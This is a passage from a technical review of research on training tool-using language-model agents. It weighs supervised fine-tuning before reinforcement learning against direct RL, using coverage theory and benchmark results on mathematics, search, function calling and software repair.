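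Common RL algorithms have no such filter. Online DPO samples responses from the current model and learns from their scores, and the number of responses and scores it needs can both grow with the coverage coefficient. GRPO also scores whatever the model produces, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. Foster and colleagues also proved, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, that no algorithm can match SpannerSampling if it explores only by training the model on a modified objective, so in this setting a better loss function does not make up for responses the model fails to sample.

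Foster and colleagues lower the requirement for tasks with many steps. Their algorithm's resource use depends on how much more likely the best reachable model is than the starting model to take a given action at each step, rather than to produce the whole response. If the best reachable model is at most twice as likely to take any given action, the ratio for a ten-step response can be as high as 2^10, or 1,024, but the ratio per step is only 2. The general version of the algorithm must return to states it has visited and try again from there. This is easy when a model is only writing text, since the learner can keep the first part of the response. For an agent, it means rewinding the environment, which is feasible in a simulated computer but not on a live website after the agent has placed an order.

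These theorems apply to a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer and its input features stay fixed. Foster and colleagues say that extending the theorems to more general models is perhaps the most important question they leave open, and they are unsure how to handle transformers, which current language models use.

### What training on examples does for coverage

SFT should improve coverage, and Chen and colleagues come closest to proving it. For a chosen number N, their "coverage profile" is the share of responses in the data that the model produces at most 1/N as often as they appear there. With N = 100, a response that makes up 10% of the data for some prompt counts as uncovered if the model produces it at most 0.1% of the time. They proved that best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes N attempts and a checker keeps the best one, works if and only if the share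 of uncovered responses is small.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem is that training a model to predict the next token also improves its coverage, and does so faster than the loss suggests. Because the loss is logarithmic, a response to which the model gives almost no probability adds a very large amount to it, so a model that minimises the loss can't leave many of its training examples uncovered. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task at three different lengths, the gap between model and data grew with length, but the coverage profile did not. Long tasks may therefore not need the exponentially many attempts that the total loss, which tends to grow with the length of the response, would seem to imply.

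The researchers present the theorem as a result about pretraining, but they note that its setting, in which each prompt comes with a response to imitate, is closer to SFT. The theorem supports the idea that a cold start supplies coverage, but the model gains coverage only of what the examples contain. If only one example response in ten is successful, the model has to cover the data ten times as well to get the same benefit.

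SFT can leave a model weak on cases that are underrepresented in its demonstrations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), the researchers deliberately created such a weakness by removing many of the high-risk cases from a diagnostic agent's demonstrations. After SFT, the model performed well overall but was weak on those rare cases. A developer who checked only the average score before starting RL would have missed this.

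More SFT does not always improve coverage either. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, coverage sometimes got worse late in training while the gap between model and data kept shrinking, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best for repeated sampling. Developers can't compute the coverage profile directly, because they don't know the true probabilities behind their data. *TailSFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning before RL, instead uses pass@k with a large k, the measure on which Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions.

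Unlike RL, though, best-of-N sampling never updates the model, so it can't use a success on one task to get better at another. Chen and colleagues write that the minimal conditions for RL to succeed remain unclear.

### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses RL itself, using simple algorithms related to GRPO. In its setting, a response is a sequence of N tokens, each with k possible values, and only one sequence is correct. An outcome reward is 1 for that sequence and 0 for any other. A model that guesses at random succeeds with probability 1/k^N.

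They first show that if the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, RL can raise this to near certainty with a number of scored attempts roughly proportional to 1/α. A success rate of one in a thousand therefore requires many attempts, but a manageable number. Prompts on which the model does no better than random are the main difficulty. To describe these, the researchers define a "likelihood quantile". If 5% of prompts have a success probability of α or less, then α is the quantile at 5%, and bringing the error rate down to 5% takes about 1/α scored attempts. If the quantile is close to 1/k^N, as it is for random guessing, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the response.

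They call this the base model barrier. With n correct examples, supervised training reaches an error rate of about 1/n, times a constant that depends on how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. RL with outcome rewards can need exponentially many attempts to get substantially below that rate. The researchers proved that no method using so few examples can guarantee a better quantile, so better supervised training would not help in general.

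This result poses a problem for the usual argument for a cold start. It implies that, in the worst case, imitation either nearly solves a task or leaves it exponentially hard, with no useful partial ability for RL to build on. Real models do have such partial ability, as R1-Zero's progress on AIME showed. The worst case depends on problems that the training examples give no information about, whereas real tasks tend to have a lot in common.

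If a process reward confirms after every token that the response is right so far, the learner can find the first token, then the second, and so on. With k options at each of N positions, it needs up to about k guesses per position, so the total number of guesses grows with N × k instead of k^N. For ten positions with ten options each, leaving out other factors, that is 100 guesses instead of 10 billion.

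With a good process reward, supervised training still reduces the amount of RL needed, but RL can learn without it. For a somewhat narrower class of problems, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that training on a modest number of examples before RL removes the factor k, so the amount of RL needed grows with N alone.

This appears to conflict with the result of Foster and colleagues, whose algorithm needs few scores even when coverage is poor. The difference seems to be how much a learner finds out from a failure. In their setting, the reward depends smoothly on known features of the response, so a low score on one response helps predict the scores of similar ones. With an all-or-nothing reward, a failed attempt rules out only that one sequence. Agents with a sparse reward are closer to the second case.

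*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also finds that more frequent feedback can have exponential benefits, but for a different reason. In its setting, the learner gets one noisy yes-or-no signal per segment of an attempt. The total reward in a long segment can be so high that the signal is almost always "yes", which makes it hard to tell good behaviour from better behaviour. The bound on the difficulty of learning contains the factor exp(H × r / 2m), where H is the number of steps in an attempt, m is the number of segments and r is the maximum reward per step. With 20 steps and r = 1, the factor is about 22,000 for one segment and 2.7 for ten. The work concerns simple mathematical environments, not language models.

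Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested their theory on an artificial task with responses of 128 tokens and 32 choices per token. After supervised training, the model had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving the right response on 4 of the 32 prompt types. RL with an outcome reward did not improve the model on any of these four types in 4,000 steps of 1,024 prompts each. RL with a process reward raised the average probability of a right response on them.

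They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers to each. The post-trained model was more reliable overall, but both models failed some problems on every attempt. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it closely, because Qwen3-8B's post-training included methods other than RL, and a model that fails a problem 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of a few per cent on it.

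### Raising and suppressing a behaviour before RL

The theorems concern idealised learners, but Clay and colleagues changed coverage in real language models while keeping the rest of the training the same. In their study of the film quotation, they compared each unmodified model with two altered versions. They fine-tuned one version on data that included the quotation, to raise its probability. They trained the other to make the quotation less likely, until the model stopped producing it. All versions then went through RL with a sparse reward. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation before and after RL.

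| Model | Raised by SFT: before → after RL | Unmodified: before → after RL | Suppressed: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Comparisons within a row are the most informative because they hold the model fixed. Qwen3-1.7B ended at 98.7% when it started from 14%, and at 10% when it started from about 0.5%. Size alone gave no advantage, as the largest model was the only unmodified one that never produced the quotation.

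The results for low starting rates are less clear-cut than Clay and colleagues describe. They write that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely" under the sparse reward, but its success rate rose about twentyfold. The reported runs also lasted only around 100 steps, so Qwen3-1.7B might have improved further with more training.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a single competition problem from AIME 2025. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy a certain equation, and the answer is 117. The researchers again raised or suppressed the probability of the correct answer, then ran RL with either the sparse reward or the dense one. The table shows the share of 128 attempts that were correct.

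| Training | Raised by SFT | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0.00% |
| RL with sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.00% |
| RL with dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.00% |

The model fine-tuned on the solution did far better than the unmodified model when the reward was sparse, but the unmodified model overtook it when the reward was dense. Some of the unmodified model's solutions followed routes that were not in the fine-tuning data. So for this one problem, a dense reward built from the known solution made the demonstrations unnecessary.

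With the dense reward, the suppressed model still never gave the right answer, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a response could earn without the correct answer. A response could earn 0.6 by reaching all five milestones or by answering 118, which comes from counting one pair twice. The model had apparently relearned most of the solution but not the final number, which the researchers had trained it to avoid. A suppressed answer may be harder to recover than an unfamiliar one is to learn, so the last column of each table is a poor guide to models that have never seen a task.

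Clay and colleagues conclude that sufficiently dense and accurate rewards can teach behaviours that the starting model almost never produces. Their evidence does not quite support this. Before training, the mathematics model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts. For the quotation, they also tried a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, but Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0% and Qwen3-8B stayed at zero.

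Qwen3-8B probably failed because the partial credit it earned under edit distance did not lead it to the target. It did not lack reward, since almost any text earns some credit. But a sentence can share many letters with the quotation without giving a language model anything useful to build on. The process rewards of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu are much more helpful because each one confirms that the response so far is the beginning of the correct one. Few agent tasks have a checker that can do this, and rewards for partial progress in working agents usually give less guidance than these process rewards but more than edit distance.

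### From coverage to cold starts

With a sparse reward, RL can only start if the model has some chance of success on at least some of its training tasks. In theory, this coverage does not have to come from SFT on demonstrations. It may come from pretraining, as it did for Qwen2-7B and the film quotation, or from the developer's general instruction tuning. Less coverage is needed if the reward confirms intermediate steps or if the learner can retry from the middle of an attempt. Huang and colleagues also give an exception for some classes of model, where an algorithm that deliberately explores unusual responses can succeed despite poor coverage.

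The learning claim is therefore close to true by definition when the starting model has no chance of success on any task and the reward is sparse. Something like this seems to happen in practice when a task requires an unfamiliar format. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), direct RL failed to teach a base model to build a database and look things up in it, even with a dedicated prompt and rewards for the right format. The model went back to answering from memory. Starting RL from an early SFT checkpoint fixed this.

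When the chance of success is small but not zero, the theory supports only the claim that RL needs more attempts without supervised fine-tuning, and the number needed may be practical. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts. At a success rate of one in a thousand, that many attempts would include about 5,300 successes even if the model never improved. At one in a million, which is roughly the chance of getting twenty calls in a row right when each has a 50% chance, they would include about five.

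The bounds probably overstate how much coverage real agents need. A worst-case bound shows that some problem, chosen for its hardness, is hard for every algorithm. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues involves a single prompt, so the learner has no easier task to practise on. The film quotation is similar, because learning a simpler quotation wouldn't help. A training set for agents usually contains tasks of many difficulties, and a model that learns to use a search tool on one-step questions has a better chance on five-step questions. *TailSFT* notes that this kind of transfer can help with harder prompts, although the initial success rate still determines what RL can learn from at the start. None of the bounds predicts how much transfer to expect.

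In another respect, the theory may understate the difficulty. A model can have enough coverage to start RL and still train poorly, as the sparse-reward run on the mathematics problem showed. The theorems also assume fixed features and well-behaved updates, but a real run can become unstable or stop producing varied responses before the model has learned from its successes.

A developer can measure coverage before paying for demonstrations by running the starting model many times on the training tasks. But a low success rate is hard to distinguish from zero. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts on average, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success.

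## Agents trained by reinforcement learning alone

Since March 2025, several groups have trained tool-using agents by direct RL and reported scores that match or beat those of models trained on demonstrations. These agents run code, search for information, call functions or repair software. The mathematics results are the strictest test of whether RL alone can teach tool use, because the mathematics agents started from base models, while most of the others started from instruct or reasoning models.

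### Running code to solve mathematics problems

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, gave a model a Python interpreter and trained it on 28,740 competition problems. They started from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's base models for mathematics. In a short prompt, they asked the model to combine reasoning with programs. When the model finished a block of code, the system ran it, inserted the output and let the model continue. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. By default the model could run code only once per problem, because tool calls slowed training. A step took 118 seconds without them and 237 seconds with one call allowed.

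The 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.3% of the problems on AIME 2024, about 14 points more than a model that went through RL without the interpreter. Alibaba's instruct version of the same base model, which had been through both SFT and RL, solved 26.7% with the interpreter. So did rStar-Math-7B, a model trained by SFT that had no tool. AIME has only 30 problems and each model made one attempt at each, so the lead over both comes to five problems. Across five tests, the lead over Alibaba's model averages 8.7 points. (*ToRL* gives 14.7, but its stated average does not match its own scores.)

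About 40% of the base model's responses already contained code at the start of training. RL raised this share to 80% within 100 steps and also taught the model to write code that ran.

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started from a less favourable position, with Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model. The model could run code up to five times per problem, later ten. Before RL, access to the interpreter lowered its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 51.9% to 18.0%. With the interpreter, it scored 1.7% on AIME 2024. After RL with a reward for the final outcome, on problems from two public collections, its scores with the interpreter were 88.4% on MATH-500 and 50.5% on AIME. Coverage before RL was poor on AIME but not on easier problems. At the 18% success rate on MATH-500, about 80% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

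The same method raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's score on AIME 2024 from 7.1% to 59.9%. ReTool, an agent of the same size that had a cold start before RL, scored 67.0%, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a cold start boosts performance significantly. But ReTool started from a mathematics instruct model, which may account for some of the gap, and the two agents scored nearly the same on AIME 2025 (49.3% and 49.2%). Xue and colleagues see more varied reasoning as the advantage of direct RL. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the reasoning in both agents' correct solutions, and it identified error correction in 38.0% of their model's and 25.8% of ReTool's.

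*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) also reports that base models learned to run Python when trained on outcome rewards alone. Performance improved with model size and with the number of code runs allowed. But most of the successful solutions that used the tool ran code only once, and *ASTER* criticises direct RL for settling into such shallow tool use. A mathematics problem often needs just one calculation, so these results are weaker evidence about tasks that require a long series of calls.

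### Searching for information

*Search-R1* (2025) extends the approach of R1-Zero to questions that need outside information. The model can write a search query between two markers at any point in its reasoning. The system inserts the passages it finds, and the model can reason further and search again. Two models trained this way improved on baselines that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up passages and supplies them to the model. The average relative gains were 41% and 20% with the same search system, training data and pretrained models. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar agent trained with GRPO and no examples of reasoning to imitate.

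Both projects suggest that a model can learn to search as it reasons without demonstrations. However, a RAG baseline does not learn from example trajectories, so beating one does not show whether a cold start would have raised the score further.

### Calling functions

In function calling, the model receives a list of tools with descriptions and has to choose the right one and fill in its parameters. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained four small instruct models on 4,000 examples from three public datasets. They split longer conversations into single steps, so each example contained the conversation so far and the correct next call or calls. Their reward gives partial credit for a call that is nearly right:

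- **Format:** 1 point if the output has the required parts, such as reasoning and a tool call, in the right order, and 0 otherwise.
- **Tool names:** the number of tool names that appear in both the model's calls and the correct calls, divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Parameter names:** the same ratio for the names of the parameters, worked out for each correct call and added up.
- **Parameter values:** 1 point for each correct value.

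The points for names and values are then added together and rescaled to run from −3 to 3:

correctness = 6 × (points earned / maximum points) − 3

The total reward is the correctness score plus the format point, so it ranges from −3 to 4.

Suppose a user wants two tickets for a concert at the Sydney Opera House on 20 October. The correct call uses a booking tool with three parameters: venue, date and quantity. A call can earn 1 point for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 3 for the values, for a maximum of 5. If the model picks the right tool and venue but gets the date wrong and leaves out the quantity, it earns 1 point for the tool, 2/3 for the parameter names and 1 for the venue. The total of 2.67 points gives a correctness score of 0.2 and a total reward of 1.2.

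Qian and colleagues used groups of four attempts. The table shows how GRPO would treat a group that contained this attempt and three other failures.

| Attempt | Tool name | Parameter names | Values | Correctness | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool, all parameters, wrong date | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 | +1.30 |
| Right tool, wrong date, no quantity | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | +0.62 |
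| Wrong tool, no parameters in common | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.75 |
| Malformed output | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.17 |

All four calls are wrong, so with a reward for exact matches only, every advantage would be 0.

Computing this reward requires a known correct tool call for every example. Direct RL in *ToolRL* therefore uses much of the same supervision as SFT. It lacks only the example reasoning, which came from DeepSeek-R1 in the SFT runs.

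The main test was the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL). Qian and colleagues compared direct RL with SFT alone and with SFT followed by RL. (Their name for direct RL is "GRPO Cold Start".)

| Starting model | Before training | SFT on 4,000 examples | SFT on 400, then RL | SFT on 4,000, then RL | Direct RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 19.4% | 40.7% | 40.9% | 42.6% | 46.2% |
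| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.0% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 47.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 35.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.1% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 45.5% | 44.1% |

Direct RL was clearly best for the Qwen models. The models that began with SFT earned higher rewards during training but did worse on the tests. Qian and colleagues suspect that SFT had made the models memorise.

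The demonstrations may have been poor, though. SFT on 4,000 examples lowered the largest model's score by more than 5 points, and a cold start that damages a model is a weak baseline for comparison. BFCL includes cases where none of the available tools fits and the model should decline to call one. The largest model got 63% of these right before training, 77% after direct RL, and only 14% after SFT on 400 examples followed by RL. The published data may also contain an error, since the results for SFT on 400 examples are identical for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in six of seven columns.

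Other results in *ToolRL* favour the cold start. On Llama, SFT alone did as well as direct RL, and SFT on 4,000 examples followed by RL did slightly better. With PPO, an older RL algorithm, the smallest Qwen model scored 43.0% after a cold start on 400 examples and 38.3% without one. On the hardest level of API-Bank, another test of function calling, all three Qwen models did better with GRPO after SFT on 4,000 examples than with direct RL. The largest scored 50.4% with the cold start and 38.2% without it.

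Zhang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia and two universities used a simpler reward in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. The model got 1 point if its output had the right format and its call matched the correct one exactly, and 0 otherwise. They trained on about 70,000 examples from two of the datasets used in *ToolRL*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the single-turn parts of BFCL rose from 77.0% to 84.8%. ToolACE-8B, which was trained with SFT on one of the same datasets, scored 82.6%.

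They also compared training methods on a fixed set of 5,518 examples. SFT on the correct calls alone gave 81.5%, SFT with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gave 82.7%, and direct RL gave 83.2%. Using half the examples for SFT and the other half for RL also gave 83.2%. Direct RL on only half the examples gave 83.0%, so adding the other half through either SFT or RL raised the score by only 0.2 points. These results suggest that a cold start was unnecessary here, but the differences are too small to show that it did harm.

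Partial credit helped in *ToolRL* but hurt in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, where an exact-match reward beat two versions with partial credit by 1 to 2 points. Zhang and colleagues think partial credit led the model to pursue superficial features of a good call. The strength of the starting model probably matters too, because a model that already gets most calls right has enough full successes to learn from. When *ToolRL* gave credit for correctness only if the whole set of calls was right, the smallest Qwen model and Llama lost 8 to 10 points, while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less than 2.

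Neither project provides much evidence about long tasks. Zhang and colleagues left multi-turn cases out of their evaluation. Qian and colleagues included them. After direct RL, the largest model solved 18% of these cases, and each of the others solved less than 4%.

### Repairing software

Software repair involves much longer trajectories. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent that can run shell commands, search a codebase, edit files and submit its work. The agent trained on 4,500 problems from real software projects, excluding projects that appear in the main test, SWE-bench Verified. The reward was 1 if the agent's changes passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. After 200 steps of RL, which took six days on 64 processors, its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42.2%. The higher score of 59% in the announcement comes from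 making 16 attempts at each problem and selecting the best.

Agents the same size as DeepSWE that learned by imitating stronger models scored between 34.4% and 40.2%. Devstral-Small, a smaller model running in different software, scored 46.6%, higher than DeepSWE.

Together AI also tried a cold start, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on trajectories from Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4, with or without the visible reasoning, before running RL. None of the four resulting models had improved after 100 steps of RL. Fine-tuning alone, however, had already brought their scores to just below the 40.2% that direct RL reached. Together AI lists these attempts among experiments that did not work and warns against drawing a negative conclusion from them.

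According to *DeepSWE Preview*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, RL started from Qwen3-32B with thinking mode enabled. This reasoning model had already been trained extensively, including a cold start of its own. When Together AI ran RL with thinking mode off, the agent improved little.

### Tasks that the model writes for itself

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, removed the training examples as well as the cold start. They made two copies of an instruct model, a generator and a solver. The generator writes a user request, a list of tools and the correct call, and the solver tries to produce that call. The generator earns a reward for tasks that are well formed and consistent, and for tasks that the solver gets right in about 25% to 75% of eight attempts. The solver's reward resembles the one in *ToolRL*. In each of three rounds, the generator trains, then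 writes 10,000 tasks, and a filter selects 2,000 of them to train the solver.

The reported average of the self-taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five function-calling tests rose from 24.9% to 47.8%, though its five final scores average 47.3%. Starting from the same model, SFT on three public datasets of 12,000 to 210,000 examples gave averages of 43.6% to 44.7%, and RL on the *ToolRL* data gave 46.1%. The self-taught model's lead depends on Seal-Tools, the only test where it came first, with 83.0% against 72.8% for the next best model. On the other four tests, RL on the *ToolRL* data and SFT on the 12,000 examples both did slightly better on average.

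The gains were much smaller for a stronger starting model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 44.0% to 48.5%, which suggests that self-generated tasks mostly bring out an ability that the weaker model had but used unreliably. Acikgoz and colleagues also reversed the usual order by fine-tuning on one of the public datasets after three rounds of training on self-generated tasks. This gave better results than either method alone, so demonstrations still helped.

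### The engineering behind the successes

Direct RL on agents often fails when developers use the standard algorithm unchanged. In *SimpleTIR*, the unmodified version scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.5% for the finished method. Xue and colleagues note that developers commonly add a cold start (supervised fine-tuning before RL) to stabilize such runs, so some agents that seem to need a cold start may instead have a problem with their RL.

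Prompts supply the call format that a cold start would otherwise teach. The *ToolRL* prompt specifies the order of the parts of a reply and gives a template for the call. Zhang and colleagues included a complete sample reply in their prompt, so the model saw one demonstration but was never trained to reproduce it. For base models, Xue and colleagues introduced tool results with a plain phrase instead of the special markers of chat formats, which such models have rarely seen.

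Format rewards help only in moderation. Zhang and colleagues found that dropping the requirement to reason in a set format lowered the score on realistic requests from 80.4% to 76.2%. But when Qian and colleagues gave format as much weight as correctness, their smallest model's score fell from 46.2% to 39.5%. Li and colleagues found that penalizing code that failed to run brought no improvement. They suspect the penalty led the model to write code too simple to solve the problem.

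**Masking tool output from the loss** matters in RL as it does in SFT. Without a mask, a successful attempt would also reinforce the text that the interpreter or search engine wrote, and the model would learn to produce tool results itself. Li and colleagues report that masking made training much more stable. Xue and colleagues also use masking, which they credit to *Search-R1* and another project, and they stop the model as soon as it completes a block of code so that it cannot invent the result.

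**Choosing solvable tasks** keeps the model from failing every attempt in a group. Li and colleagues selected their 28,740 problems from 75,149 to get a balanced range of difficulty. Together AI tried two other collections of software problems, but the model often failed every attempt and improved little. In *Tool-R0*, the generator gets no difficulty reward for a task that the solver fails in all eight attempts. Removing the difficulty reward altogether lowered performance by 4.3 points.

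**Discarding broken attempts** made the largest measured difference. Xue and colleagues traced the instability of their runs to the text that tools return. This text can differ greatly from what the model saw in pretraining, and after reading it the model is more likely to pick tokens to which it assigns very low probability. These tokens become part of the input for the next turn, and after a few turns the output can turn into nonsense.

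Low-probability tokens do particular damage in failed attempts. GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and the clipping rule caps this ratio when the advantage is positive but not when it is negative. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, and the token affects the next update ten times as strongly as it should. A failure at the end also gives a negative advantage to every earlier turn, including the good ones, which teaches the model to avoid using tools over several turns.

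The remedy in *SimpleTIR* is to exclude from the update any attempt that contains a "void turn", which is a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. This method scored 50.5% on AIME 2024. Stopping an attempt at a void turn but still learning from it scored 26.1%. Filtering by improbable tokens scored 23.3%, and filtering by high ratios scored 26.3%.

Together AI used a related filter, which ignored attempts that hit a limit on length, time or number of steps, even if the code passed the tests. An agent can find a correct fix by chance and then change unrelated files, and rewarding that attempt would reinforce the unrelated changes too. In a comparison on a smaller model, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

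### What the starting models could already do

*SimpleTIR* is the clearest counterexample to the learning claim. Its general base model at first did worse with a tool than without it, but learned to use the tool well from outcome rewards, without demonstrations. The function-calling and software agents are counterexamples only to the narrower claim that a model needs SFT for the particular task. Before RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already made 77% of the single-turn calls in BFCL correctly, and Qwen3-32B repaired 23% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

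The frequent use of Qwen models is another reason for caution, particularly in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which RL with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. One proposed explanation is that the clipping rule amplifies the Qwen model's existing tendency to reason in code. This would be directly relevant to *ToRL*, which started from the same Qwen model and measured a rise in its use of code.

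Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the problem 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that RL with meaningless rewards leads the model to recall memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers have found this contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500, and that Alibaba's report on the models acknowledges a possible overlap between training data and test sets.

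The scores on AIME 2025 are more reliable, because that competition took place after Alibaba released these models, and most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on it. The 7-billion-parameter model in *ToRL* scored 30.0% there, against 16.7% for Alibaba's instruct version with the same tool. The *SimpleTIR* model of the same size improved from 0.6% to 30.9%. Memorised answers cannot explain these results, although an existing tendency to write code might have helped.

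Direct RL has also worked on other models. In *ToolRL*, it doubled the BFCL score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 72.7% to about 82%. Both are instruct models, and SFT was just as effective on the one in *ToolRL*.

Most of the SFT baselines in these projects had no RL afterwards, so beating them does not show that RL works better without a cold start. The direct comparisons with SFT followed by RL come mainly from function calling, where one correct call earns the full reward and a capable instruct model often makes that call without further training. A cold start should matter least on such tasks, because the model already produces correct calls for RL to reinforce.

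## Experiments with and without the cold start

The most direct way to measure a cold start's effect is to train the same agent with and without the SFT phase, keeping the tasks, tools and reward the same. Five projects from 2025 and 2026 made this comparison on tasks that take several tool calls. The cold start helped in four of them, though by very different amounts, and direct RL did slightly better in the fifth.

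### Two agents that look for faulty code

The clearest disagreement is about how to train an agent to find which files and functions need to change to fix a bug. A language model can't read a large software project all at once, so the agent uses tools to search it piece by piece.

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-integrated Reinforcement Learning for Repo Deep Search*, argue for a cold start. They gave their agent six tools, which list the project's files, list what a file imports, fetch the code of a named class, function or method, and end the search. They collected about 28,000 bug reports and the code changes that fixed the bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 10,000 of these, and the researchers kept about 5,000 trajectories in which it found at least some of the right code. Their method, ToolTrain, uses these trajectories for SFT and the other 18,000 reports for RL. The RL reward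 depends on how high the agent ranks the right functions. If only one function needs to change, the agent gets 1 for ranking it first, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *One Tool Is Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion with an agent called RepoNavigator. Its only tool looks up the definition of a name in the code. In one published trajectory, the agent starts from a test in the astronomy library Astropy, follows five names from one definition to the next, and correctly identifies the faulty function.

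Both projects tested four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified. The ToolTrain score is the share of the correct files that appear among the agent's first five. The RepoNavigator score is the number of functions in both the agent's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Agent | Untrained | SFT only | SFT, then RL | Direct RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
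| ToolTrain (right files found) | 57.7% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 73.2% |
| RepoNavigator (overlap of functions) | 15.5% | 24.0% | 25.8% | 26.4% |

Both agents learned from direct RL. In ToolTrain it raised the score by 15 points, so the result supports the claim that skipping SFT makes training less efficient or limits the final score, but not the claim that RL learns nothing without SFT. Ma and colleagues think direct RL lagged because the model had to spend much of its training discovering how to use the tools.

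Zhang, Duan and colleagues argue that SFT limits what RL can achieve by keeping the model close to existing trajectories, so it explores less. They suggest a cold start helps only if the starting model is weak. That doesn't explain the disagreement very well, because RepoNavigator started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general instruct model, and ToolTrain started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size and generation that specialises in code.

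Comparing the two finished agents doesn't settle the question either. When Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested both, the ToolTrain agent found 63% of the functions that needed to change and RepoNavigator found 27%. But only 19% of the functions the ToolTrain agent named were right, compared with 30% for RepoNavigator. The rewards encouraged this difference, since only RepoNavigator's penalises extra functions at the end of the list.

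### How strong is the RepoNavigator result?

Direct RL beat SFT followed by RL by 0.68 points, equivalent to getting three to four more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified completely right. The average overlap is about 26%, so the choice of test problems alone gives each score a standard error of up to 2 points. Testing both versions on the same problems cancels some of this error, but probably not enough to make such a small gap convincing.

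Variation between training runs is another source of error. Zhang, Duan and colleagues report no repeated runs, so they don't directly measure how much the scores would change with a different random seed, but another of their experiments gives some idea. When they varied the weight between the two parts of the reward from 0.4 to 0.6, the overlap after direct RL ranged from 25.9% to 27.2%. They describe these scores as stable, but if a 1.3-point range counts as stable, the 0.68-point gap between direct RL and the version with a cold start can't be treated as meaningful. At the least favourable weight, direct RL leads by only 0.13 points.

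The two parts of the reward count equally in the main experiment. One measures how well the agent's answer matches the correct set of functions, and the other is the share of its tool calls that work. Suppose four functions need to change, and an agent names three, two of them correctly. It earns 0.57 for the answer. If four of its five tool calls worked, it earns another 0.8, for a total of 1.37. An agent that names no correct functions can still earn a full point for valid calls, so direct RL gets a signal even from groups in which every answer is wrong.

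Without the credit for valid calls, direct RL reached an overlap of only 24.3%, about the same as SFT alone and 1.5 points below SFT followed by RL with the full reward. There is no result for SFT followed by RL on the answer alone, which would be the most important comparison here.

Other features of the experiment made direct RL easier. The researchers had the untrained model attempt each training task 16 times and discarded any task on which every attempt scored zero. A cold start would probably have helped most on those tasks. The prompt named a file and function to begin from, usually a test, so the agent didn't have to search the whole project for a starting point. The software also forced tool calls into the right format.

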